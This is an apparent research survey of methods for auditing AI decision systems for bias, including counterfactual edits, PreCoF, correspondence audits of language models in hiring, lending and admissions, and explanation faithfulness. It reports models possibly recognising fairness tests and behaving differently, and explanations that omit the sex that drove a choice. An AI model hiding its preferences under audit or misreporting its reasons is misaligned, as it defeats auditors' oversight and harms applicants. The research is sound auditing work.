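The simplest remedy is to ask for several edits, each involving a different detail. For the applicant with 5.6 years, the answer would then have to include the change of group. The auditor must define "different", or the model could offer 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 extra years as three edits. The request should also allow edits that change two details at once, since changing the group alone would not flip the decision for the applicant with 5.2 years.

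Researchers had already proposed giving applicants a varied set of counterfactuals so that they could choose the change that suited them. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough counterfactuals would reveal the whole model, which gives companies with trade secrets a reason to withhold them. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to release can pick those that serve its own interests, so an auditor needs to be able to request them directly.

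The auditor can also limit which details may change. If only the group may change, the test is direct. The applicant with 5.6 years gets in and the one with 5.2 does not. But the auditor then chooses the characteristic to test, as in a correspondence audit, and loses the chance that the model's edits will reveal a proxy nobody had thought of.

A compromise is to hold the job qualifications fixed and let the model change anything else, such as the name, address, clubs or explanation for a gap. In the scoring example, fixing experience and the degree leaves only the group to change. For Marta Reyes, the payroll analyst with two years of parental leave, the auditor could fix the jobs and their dates and let the model change only the stated reason for the gap. This would rule out the model's original edit, which was ambiguous because it filled the gap with two more years of payroll work. Someone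 still has to decide what counts as a qualification, and an employer that values recent experience might object that the gap itself is relevant.

Requiring edits to be realistic can hide evidence of discrimination. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A search limited to counterfactuals that resemble people in the data could never find that a rejected woman would have got the job if she had been taller, which is the edit an auditor would want to see. For the same reason, the researchers allow edits that nobody could carry out, such as a change of race.

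### Counting edits across many applicants

Greene and colleagues suggested that gender and words associated with women would have kept appearing in counterfactuals for Amazon's biased recruiting tool. Counting how often each feature appears would fail in the scoring example, because even a million truthful minimal edits would all involve experience and never the group.

The sizes of those edits would still reveal the penalty. A graduate with 5.2 years needs 0.3 more years in group A and 0.7 more in group B. At ten points a year, the difference of 0.4 years equals the four points that the rule takes away. Goethals and colleagues describe an earlier tool, CERTIFAI, which compares the average distance that women and men must cover to reach a favourable decision. A raw average would mix the penalty with any real difference in qualifications, so an auditor should compare applicants with the same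 experience and education.

PreCoF (Predictive Counterfactual Fairness) counts which details flip decisions instead of searching for the smallest edit that does. For every rejected person, it changes each detail separately and records every change that reverses the decision. Goethals and colleagues designed it this way because a case can have many valid counterfactuals, and a developer who chose the distance measure, or which counterfactual to report first, could use that freedom to hide bias.

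They first look for what they call explicit bias, where changing only the protected characteristic flips the decision. They tested random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on public datasets. In 1994 US census data, 13 women would have received a prediction of high income if their records had described them as men, while only one man would have received it if described as a woman. In data on law students, 45 people who were not white would have received a favourable prediction if described as white, and three white people would have received one if described as another race.

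Each of the three white people whose cases ran the other way could truthfully say that race had decided the prediction. But anyone who saw only those cases would have the wrong idea of which group the model tended to disadvantage, so a single flip can't show that tendency.

The second part of PreCoF looks for implicit bias, in which a model that never sees the protected characteristic uses some other detail that puts the group at a disadvantage. The researchers remove the characteristic, train the model again and compute, for each remaining detail j:

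$$\text{PreCoF}(j) = \text{CoF}(j, \text{protected group}) - \text{CoF}(j, \text{everyone else})$$

CoF(j, group) is the share of the group's rejected members whose decision flips when only detail j changes. If the detail is a number, the software tries the values that divide the data into tenths. If it is a category, the software tries up to ten of the most common values.

In the researchers' toy example, a model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend School 2 or have a low IQ. It predicts failure for four of the five girls and three of the five boys. Changing the school reverses the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so the school's PreCoF is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Changing the IQ reverses it for one boy and no girls, so IQ's PreCoF is −1/3. Hobbies correlate with sex more strongly than any other feature, but their PreCoF is 0 because the model ignores them. PreCoF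 therefore identifies features that the model uses, whereas a search for features correlated with sex would have picked out hobbies.

In a real dataset on school grades, three boys would have received a better prediction as girls when the model was given each pupil's sex, and no girl would have received one as a boy. When the researchers removed sex from the data, the school a pupil attended became the detail that most distinguished the girls' explanations, and more girls attended the school with lower average grades. The gap between boys' and girls' rates of favourable predictions widened from 4.3 to 11.5 percentage points, although the girls' actual grades were higher on average. An auditor who looked only for edits that changed a pupil's sex would have concluded that the model was unfair to boys.

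PreCoF can also undercount the worst cases. In the law student data, changing a single detail flipped a rejection more often for white people than for others, for almost every detail except the law school entrance exam score. The rejected white people were closer to the decision boundary, so a low count for a group might mean that it is more heavily disadvantaged. Goethals and colleagues suggest extending the method to changes in two or more details, and warn that the patterns are trustworthy only if both groups are large enough.

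The PreCoF paper leaves it to policymakers to decide whether a detail such as school or marital status is a fair basis for a decision. Its experiments covered only data in tables, where software can go through every column. A résumé has no fixed set of columns. If an auditor counts the edits a language model chooses to propose, the totals will partly reflect which edits the model tends to propose. PreCoF was meant to remove this freedom to choose edits.

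### Using a second classifier to catch proxies

An edit may change several ordinary details that together make an applicant look like a member of another group. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, look for this with two classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. The first decides on a loan without seeing the applicant's sex, and the second tries to guess the applicant's sex from the same information.

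In one example, a bank's software refuses a loan to Anna, a young researcher who got a permanent contract two months earlier. A search program adjusts the length of her contract, her monthly income and her regular transactions until the bank's software approves the loan. A second classifier labelled Anna's original profile as female, but it labels the approved profile as male.

The researchers generate several approved versions of each rejected profile and call the share that change group "counterfactual flips":

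$$\text{CFlips} = \frac{\text{approved versions that the second classifier puts in another group}}{\text{all approved versions}}$$

A woman's score is 1 if both of her approved versions look male and 0 if neither does. The researchers average these scores separately for the rejected women and the rejected men, and consider the lending software fair by this measure if the two averages are equal.

CFlips ignores how far each version is from the original. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), by the same researchers, adds a measure that ranks the versions, generally from closest to most distant, and gives more weight to those ranked higher. Suppose a woman has two approved versions, one of which looks male. CFlips is 0.5 whichever one it is. The second measure, whose best possible score is 1, is about 0.39 if the closer version looks male and about 0.61 if the more distant one does.

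In the Reyes example, this method might show that removing parental leave makes the résumé look more like a man's, even if the auditor had not thought of leave as a proxy. But the method can detect a proxy only if the edit changes it, so it would miss the penalty in the scoring example. Adding 0.3 years of experience leaves the group B label in place, and the second classifier would still put the applicant in group B.

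A decision-flipping edit can also raise a false alarm. Cornacchia and colleagues write that Anna's case "demonstrates decision bias", but if men in the data earn more, a higher income will make almost anyone's profile look more male. A lender with a good reason to consider income would therefore produce flips too. Elsewhere in the paper they say, more cautiously, that a flip could be a warning sign. Comparing men and women can't rule out a false alarm either, since a justified criterion that favours men would also produce more flips for women.

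### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

An edit that changes only an applicant's race seems to be the clearest evidence a self-audit could produce, and it fits a common legal test. In the US case Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, cited by the online publication Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same.

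Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong way to define discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, for instance by changing the name on an application, but objects to the idea that two applicants could be identical except for race.

Kohler-Hausmann defends the view that slavery, colonisation, segregation and unequal access to work and housing created racial categories and gave them their meaning, so race is not simply a trait people have, like height. Those categories affect how people interpret an applicant's other characteristics, so changing the race may also change what the rest of the application means. Reyes's case illustrates a similar problem with sex. If an auditor changes only the sex, the résumé describes a man who took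 two years of parental leave. Few men do that, so an employer might read the same line differently.

Kohler-Hausmann also calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word both describes and condemns an action. Applying it requires an account of what the social category is and a view of what would be fair, and a causal measurement can't supply either. Kohler-Hausmann grants that experiments with matched applicants can produce evidence of discrimination, but attributes this to a widely shared conviction that people with the same credentials should get the same treatment. The scoring example depends on a similar judgment that experience and a degree are fair grounds for a decision and group membership is not.

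The objection has spread to research on automated decisions. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that counterfactual methods for fairness and explanation might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

The best reply is in Weinberger's (2023) *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, which argues that most such experiments change a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself, and observe whether the decision-maker responds. The test can work even if race is as complicated and as dependent on society as Kohler-Hausmann says, because it requires only a signal that reliably indicates race outside the experiment.

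Weinberger borrows an example from Kohler-Hausmann, who imagines a society where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else must step off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann uses it to show that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would fail to understand the society, because people are making way for a Royal and not for a cape. Weinberger agrees that putting a cape on an ordinary person would not explain why Royals are privileged. But if other people then stepped aside, the experiment would show that they treat Royals differently.

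An auditor who uses names to signal race has to make sure that they do. Weinberger recalls that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan chose names for their 2004 résumé experiment by using birth records and surveying people about which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among Black Americans but did not suggest a Black person to the people surveyed. In a self-audit, a flip caused by a new name is evidence about race only if the model associates the names with race and the names do not also suggest a different age or social class.

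This reply defends only the claim that a model treated an applicant worse because the application signalled a particular race, which is narrower than the claim Kohler-Hausmann attacks. It does not explain why such treatment is wrong, or cover every way race affects a person's chances. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that causal inference researchers mostly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equate that effect with disparate treatment. If the two are not the same, a court could dismiss a valid complaint because a test of this kind found no effect.

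Weinberger also accepts that the objection succeeds in some cases. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we compare him with a woman married to a man, the employer discriminated by sex. If we compare him with a woman married to a woman, whom the employer would also have fired, the decision seems to depend on sexual orientation instead. No further fact about the employee can settle which comparison is right. Reyes's auditor similarly has to choose whether to compare Reyes with a man who took two years of parental leave or a man who worked without a break.

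### Letting the rest of the application change

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) respond to Kohler-Hausmann by changing the protected characteristic and then adjusting the details it would have affected. They use "counterfactual" differently from *PreCoF* and self-audits, which start with the opposite decision and look for an edit that would produce it. Alvarez and Ruggieri start with a different sex or race and ask what decision would have followed, which might be the same one. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) lists purpose, assumptions and what researchers modify among the differences between the two traditions.

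In an example from Alvarez and Ruggieri, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of $35,000 and an account balance of $7,048. An older method, situation testing, would compare the bank's decisions on women and men with finances similar to hers. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that being a woman may have lowered her salary and balance. They use a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects each financial detail, to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. They then compare women who resemble her with men who resemble this imagined man. If the bank rejects a larger share of the women, they count the case as potential discrimination.

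Researchers tried both methods on 5,000 simulated loan applications, including 1,712 from women. The simulated bank looked only at salary and balance, but the researchers had generated the data so that being a woman reduced both. With 15 people in each comparison group, situation testing identified 55 women as potential victims of discrimination, and the new method identified 288, including all 55.

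The additional cases depend entirely on the adjustment. In these cases, the bank rejected on average 92% of the similar women and 99% of the men with similar finances, so it was not treating women worse than men in the same financial position. But it rejected only 5% of the men with the higher, adjusted finances. The new method therefore measures how far a bank's criteria pass on a disadvantage that began elsewhere. This is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment, although Alvarez and Ruggieri had European law on indirect discrimination in mind. Changing only the sex on these applications would never have flipped a decision, because the bank did not use sex to decide.

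The adjustment depends on how accurate the causal model is, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check the model against. They want experts and the people affected to agree on a model in advance. A second essay in Phenomenal World notes that a related causal method still treats race as a switch at the top of a diagram, with effects that flow down to everything else. Kohler-Hausmann rejects that view of race. To apply counterfactual situation testing to Reyes, an auditor would have to estimate how much of the two-year gap would have remained if Reyes had been a man, and what work would have filled the rest.

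## Correspondence audits run from outside the model

In a correspondence audit, the auditor writes both matched applications, so the result does not depend on which edit the model would have proposed. Researchers have tested dozens of language models this way. Their results differ on which groups the models favour, partly because they designed their audits differently.

### From employers to models

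Researchers first used the method on human employers. In the 2004 experiment whose choice of names Weinberger discusses, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

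For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Men and women did equally well on average, although some companies clearly favoured one sex. An average across many employers or models can therefore hide biases that cancel out.

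When researchers audit a language model, the model takes the employer's place. Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. Each prompt included only one candidate, so the model could not compare the two. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero.

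Other auditors state the characteristic outright, add a club membership or a pronoun, or change the borrower's neighbourhood. They may ask the model for a score, a salary or a ranking instead of a yes-or-no decision.

Writing thousands of matched résumés by hand is slow. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, have language models write them. A model asked to produce an older or a disabled version of a candidate may also make the candidate seem less qualified, so the researchers first generate the qualifications without any sign of identity, then add one signal in a separate step. They also include candidates who don't suit the job, because a biased system might promote an unqualified applicant as well as reject a qualified one.

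### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications, each pair with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name. In 940 pairs the model makes the same decision on both applications. In 40 it accepts only the one with the White-sounding name, and in 20 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The gap between the two acceptance rates is (40 − 20) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The 60 discordant pairs account for the whole gap, since the other 940 add equally to both rates.

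If the model had no overall preference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} \approx 6.67$$

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and 6.67 or more about 1% of the time.

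If the auditor had submitted only 200 pairs, with 8 discordant one way and 4 the other, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be 4² / 12, or 1.33. An unbiased model would reach that about a quarter of the time. At the same rates, the auditor would need about 580 pairs to reach 3.84. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and would lower 6.67 to 6.02.

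Random variation between runs makes a bias harder to detect. If this variation made another 100 of the 1,000 pairs discordant, split evenly, the counts would become 90 and 70. The gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would fall to 2.5. The auditor can compensate by submitting more pairs or averaging several fresh runs of each application.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each advertisement. Their conclusions held when they resampled whole advertisements instead of single pairs. Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. If 14 unbiased models each had a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 51%. When Gao and colleagues corrected for this, the apparent race gaps of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant.

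### Which candidates hiring models favour

The oldest of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues audited, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, accepted candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The researchers point out that this gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues found within employers, but it almost equals the 2.1-point gap in that study's headline result.

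None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names at the 1% significance level, by margins from 0.61 points for GPT-4o mini to 3.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Of the 12 later models with results for sex, ten favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their evidence for the earlier generation comes from a single model.

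A model with a clear overall preference can still favor the other group in many individual cases. Llama 3.1 8B made different decisions for the two candidates in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs. Given its gap of 3.01 points, it must have accepted only the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and only the White-named candidate in about 1,460.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from the training a model receives after it first learns from text. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this more directly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (May 2026). They compared ten pairs of models, each with one model that had learned only to predict text and one that had been trained further to follow instructions and human preferences.

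The researchers tested 29 models on jobs in 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates whose résumés stated their sex, race and whether they had a disability. The candidates' qualifications also differed, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects. The 20 instruction-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

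In the ten matched pairs, the further training made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. It also made every qualification count about 3.4 to 4.5 times as much, so the disability penalty shrank relative to qualifications. The text-only models had barely responded to qualifications, so much of the increase probably comes from models starting to respond to the résumé at all.

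A screening model that ignores the application can look fair. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. An auditor can guard against this by also submitting applications from people who plainly lack the required skills.

### Which part of the signal mattered

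When a model treats two versions of a résumé differently, it is responding to something the auditor changed, but auditors often change several things at once. In November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues published *Before a Human Reads the Name*, an audit that separated a candidate's name from the adjectives around it. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. One candidate appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one.

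The researchers asked five models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, to estimate each candidate's salary. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

They then tested four of the models on 300 of the résumés, swapping the names and the descriptive words separately. When the words stayed the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three models in the recruiter's role but for only one in the expert's. When the name stayed the same, the words typically used for men raised the estimate for all four models in both roles. Where the name had a detectable effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. It had no detectable effect for GPT-4o mini in either role.

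In a self-audit, a model might propose replacing "understanding" with "technical". An auditor who saw only the result of a name swap would not know that the adjective mattered.

### Comparing demographic edits with reruns

A candidate who drops off a shortlist after a name change may have dropped off even if the model had been rerun with the original name. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of changing names and of rerunning the model in November 2026. They tested two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two decision models, JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text.

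The researchers used 572 CVs for 11 jobs. Each model rated every CV on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The five highest-scoring candidates for each job made the shortlist. To measure random variation, the researchers scored the unchanged CVs seven times and compared each run's shortlist with one based on average scores. They then edited one CV at a time, adding a single line that gave a name or stated a sex, ethnicity or region of origin, and left the other candidates' scores as they were.

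| Model | Shortlisted candidates lost on a rerun, % | Shortlisted candidates lost after a demographic edit, % |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.9 | 0 to 8.2 |
| Laya | 0 | 11.8 to 23.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6 | 24.5 to 50.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3 | 3.7 to 14.8 |

Demographic edits changed the two OpenAI models' shortlists about as much as reruns did, or somewhat less in the case of GPT-6.1 Sol. The edits had no statistically significant effect on either model's average scores or ranks. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out bias, because so much random variation could conceal it. GPT-6 Luna might reject an applicant on one run and shortlist them on the next, regardless of the name on the CV.

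JEV is much more consistent, so the researchers could detect very small biases in it. The largest favoured candidates whose CVs listed their origin as Africa over those from North America, by 0.37 points on the 100-point scale.

The results for Laya show why an auditor should compare edited CVs with each other, not only with the original. Laya always gives the same answer to the same input, but adding almost any line pushed candidates down the ranking, even a line that identified them as male or White. Adding "Asian" as the ethnicity removed half of the candidates GPT-6 Luna had shortlisted, but adding "White" removed 39%. The effect of ethnicity is the difference between those two results, which is hard to separate from noise here.

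An auditor can also swap one name for another from the same group. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with four embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers, to rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. Changing the sex or race that a name suggested removed 46% of résumés from the top five on average. But swaps within a group, simulated typing errors and changes to line breaks sometimes affected the rankings about as much. Because the models were also sensitive to changes unrelated to race or sex, their response to a new name was not in itself evidence of racial or sexual bias.

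### Loans and university places

Audits of lending have mostly found disadvantages for Black applicants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) report that several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black mortgage applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. In one experiment, they made 6,000 applications from 1,000 real loan records, stating the applicant's race and varying the credit score, and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

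The audit varied applicants' credit scores, so the team could express the racial gap in credit score points. According to their slides, *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, the approval rate for Black applicants was 8.5 percentage points lower, the same effect as taking 120 points off their credit score. Their interest rate was 0.35 percentage points higher, equivalent to losing 30 points. The gap was wider for applicants with weaker finances, who were presumably closer to the cut-off.

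*Hidden in the Reasons*, published in November 2026, varied the neighbourhood instead of stating the applicant's race. It used 8,373 pairs, each with two neighbourhoods of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The largest gap in denials came from Llama 3.1 8B on Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The prompts did not include credit scores or savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with a complete application.

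The paper also shows that an audit of decisions alone can miss a difference in treatment. Mistral 7B denied both versions at nearly the same rate, but when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for the minority neighbourhood. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave the uninformative reason "Other" in 51.3% of these cases, compared with 7.7% for the matched White neighbourhoods.

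Bowen and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt reduced the racial gap, but the later study had mixed results. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1. An instruction to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, widened Qwen2.5 7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. The researchers did not use the message format the models were trained on, which may have affected their responses to these instructions.

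In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) studied signals of family income in university admissions. They invented 30,000 applicants and asked four small open models to admit or reject them at 60 US institutions. They estimated the effect of each signal statistically among applicants with similar academic records, rather than using matched pairs. Eligibility for an application fee waiver, a sign of low income, multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9 to 5.9, depending on the model. Being the first in the family to attend university also raised the odds considerably.

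The applicant's postcode had a small effect in the opposite direction. Moving from the poorest fifth of postcodes to the richest raised the odds of admission by 12% to 32%. An auditor who tested only postcodes would have concluded that the models slightly favoured the rich and missed a much larger preference for applicants openly identified as poor.

The output format also affected admissions. The Llama 3.1 model rejected nearly everyone when allowed only a one-word answer, but admitted applicants at plausible rates when it also had to give a short explanation. Nghiem and colleagues write in their summary that explanations amplified the models' preference for poorer applicants, but in their regressions the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status generally weakened.

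### Why audits reach opposite conclusions

Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names among the models that Gao and colleagues tested in hiring. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, the same model had the strongest bias against minority neighbourhoods in lending. The direction of a model's bias can therefore vary between settings.

Those two audits differed in the task, the signal and the amount of information in the application. A name suggests the applicant's race, while the mortgage prompt gave the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents, which a model may associate with property values as well as with race. Keita and colleagues asked for salaries instead of decisions and found an advantage for men, whereas most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to select women for interviews. Background information in the prompt can also affect the results. Keita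 and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple anti-bias instructions stopped working when the prompt included realistic context, resulting in gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

Most of these studies differ in several ways, so comparing their results cannot isolate why they disagree. Lukk (2026) offered one explanation after testing how models allocate charitable aid. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If that reversal were general, question format could explain much of the disagreement between audits.

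### Testing the audit itself

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, published in September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models with freely available weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3.

For each of the three areas, the study used 12 nameless applications or patient records. Each was paired with 40 names, five for every combination of sex and four racial or ethnic groups, which made 480 versions per area. Each model gave every version a priority rating from 1 to 5 and, separately, a yes-or-no decision. The models also ranked sets of four applications, with ties allowed.

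Some of the sets contained the same application under four names, which makes the purpose of the test fairly obvious. Others disguised the purpose by using four applications of different quality. Across the disguised sets, the researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position in the list. A model could not detect the test from one prompt, but the researchers could isolate the effect of race by comparing many sets.

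They planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones and women against men, in three areas and three formats. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, about half the advantage Lukk found for charitable aid. The acceptance rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

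A result like this is informative only if the audit could have detected a real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero, and these were about the size of the effects in dispute.

For hiring, the researchers added 12,000 more ranked applications after seeing their first results, and concluded that any ranking penalty for Black names was no larger than 0.052 of a place. That is smaller than the largest ranking penalty Lukk had reported, which was 0.067 of a place for Asian names. For lending and triage, the ranking tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

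The order of the applications seemed to matter at least as much as the names. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that position mattered more. An auditor who always listed White candidates first could mistake the effect of position for racial bias.

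The researchers made a similar mistake in matching, which could have led to a false finding of discrimination. When they reworded the rating instructions, one version appeared to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points. But their schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

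Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether models could identify an audit. In a new session, they showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. When they offered a list of possible purposes, the models identified every set of four applications that differed only in name as a fairness test. But they also chose that answer for 74% of disguised sets that contained no demographic comparison, so the list probably prompted it. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the obvious sets as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised sets and none of the single applications.

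Every model ranked the four applications equally whenever they differed only in the names. The models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Because the instructions allowed ties, the models may have been ranking identical qualifications equally, rather than recognising the audit and hiding their preferences. In either case, an auditor who relied on such sets would have learned nothing about how the models treat applicants in ordinary use.

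These results may be consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, whose audit found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their acceptance rates over five models, so a one-point preference in one model would have moved the average by about 0.2 points. They also used just 12 job applications, while Gao and colleagues generated four candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 advertisements. If most of the 12 were clear acceptances or rejections, changing a name could rarely have changed the decision.

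### What the auditor must choose in advance

A correspondence audit tests only the characteristics and signals the auditor thinks of. Testing Marta Reyes's payroll application with men's and women's names would not have revealed a penalty for parental leave, because both versions would have included the leave. Researchers have automated the search for such unsuspected factors. An auditor can also use matched applications to test the edits a model proposes.

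Names are also a weak signal, since a model may not associate a name with the group the auditor intended. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that each version of a résumé was meant to represent. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Besides names, these résumés included clubs and, for some groups, languages. Ul Haq and colleagues used only two names for most groups, so their results may partly reflect those particular names.

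Swapping names should have no effect in a tool that strips them out, such as Talent Fit. An auditor would have to vary the details that remain, such as schools, clubs and career gaps. Many of these also bear on an applicant's qualifications, so people could dispute whether the two versions were equally qualified.

An audit result applies only to the model, prompt and format that the auditor tested. An employer that audits yes-or-no decisions but uses rankings in practice has not tested the process its applicants face. To do that, it would need to use its own instructions and realistic applications, including some near the cut-off, and repeat the audit whenever the software supplier changes the model.

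## Whether models name the protected characteristics that move their decisions

A self-audit can expose discrimination only if the model names the characteristic that influenced its decision. Researchers have mostly studied whether models do this in the step-by-step reasoning they write before deciding and in the explanations they give alongside or after their answers, rather than in counterfactual edits. Models released between 2023 and 2025 often left sex, race and religion out of these accounts when those characteristics had changed their decisions. But they cited many other factors, and on average their explanations helped observers predict what they would decide in similar cases.

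### Comparing the account with the decision

These studies change a factor in the application, as in a correspondence audit, and test whether the model's decisions change. They then check whether the model cited that factor when it explained its decisions. For Marta Reyes, the payroll analyst with two years of parental leave, researchers might relabel the leave as travel. If the model then selected Reyes for an interview more often, but had explained its earlier rejections only by a lack of recent experience, its explanation omitted the effect of the parental leave.

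Both steps are necessary because an explanation that never mentions race is accurate if race made no difference, and a model can repeat an applicant's race from the form without disclosing that race affected its decision.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Across 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose A, now the woman, 70% of the time.

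The explanations mentioned traits or skills in more than 80% of the trials and age in more than 60%, but never sex. They also changed to fit the choice. When B was presented as a woman, one explanation favoured B for problem-solving skills. After the swap, another favoured A for the experience that comes with age.

### Measuring true and claimed influence

To compare explanations across many questions, Matton and colleagues gave each factor two scores. The first is its true influence, which measures how much the model's answers shift when the factor changes:

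$$\text{true influence}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid x_{C \to v}) \,\big\|\, P(\text{answer} \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the original question, V is the set of other values that factor C could take, and $x_{C \to v}$ is the question with C changed to v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart. In the nurse example, swapping the sexes changed the probabilities of choosing A and B from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30:

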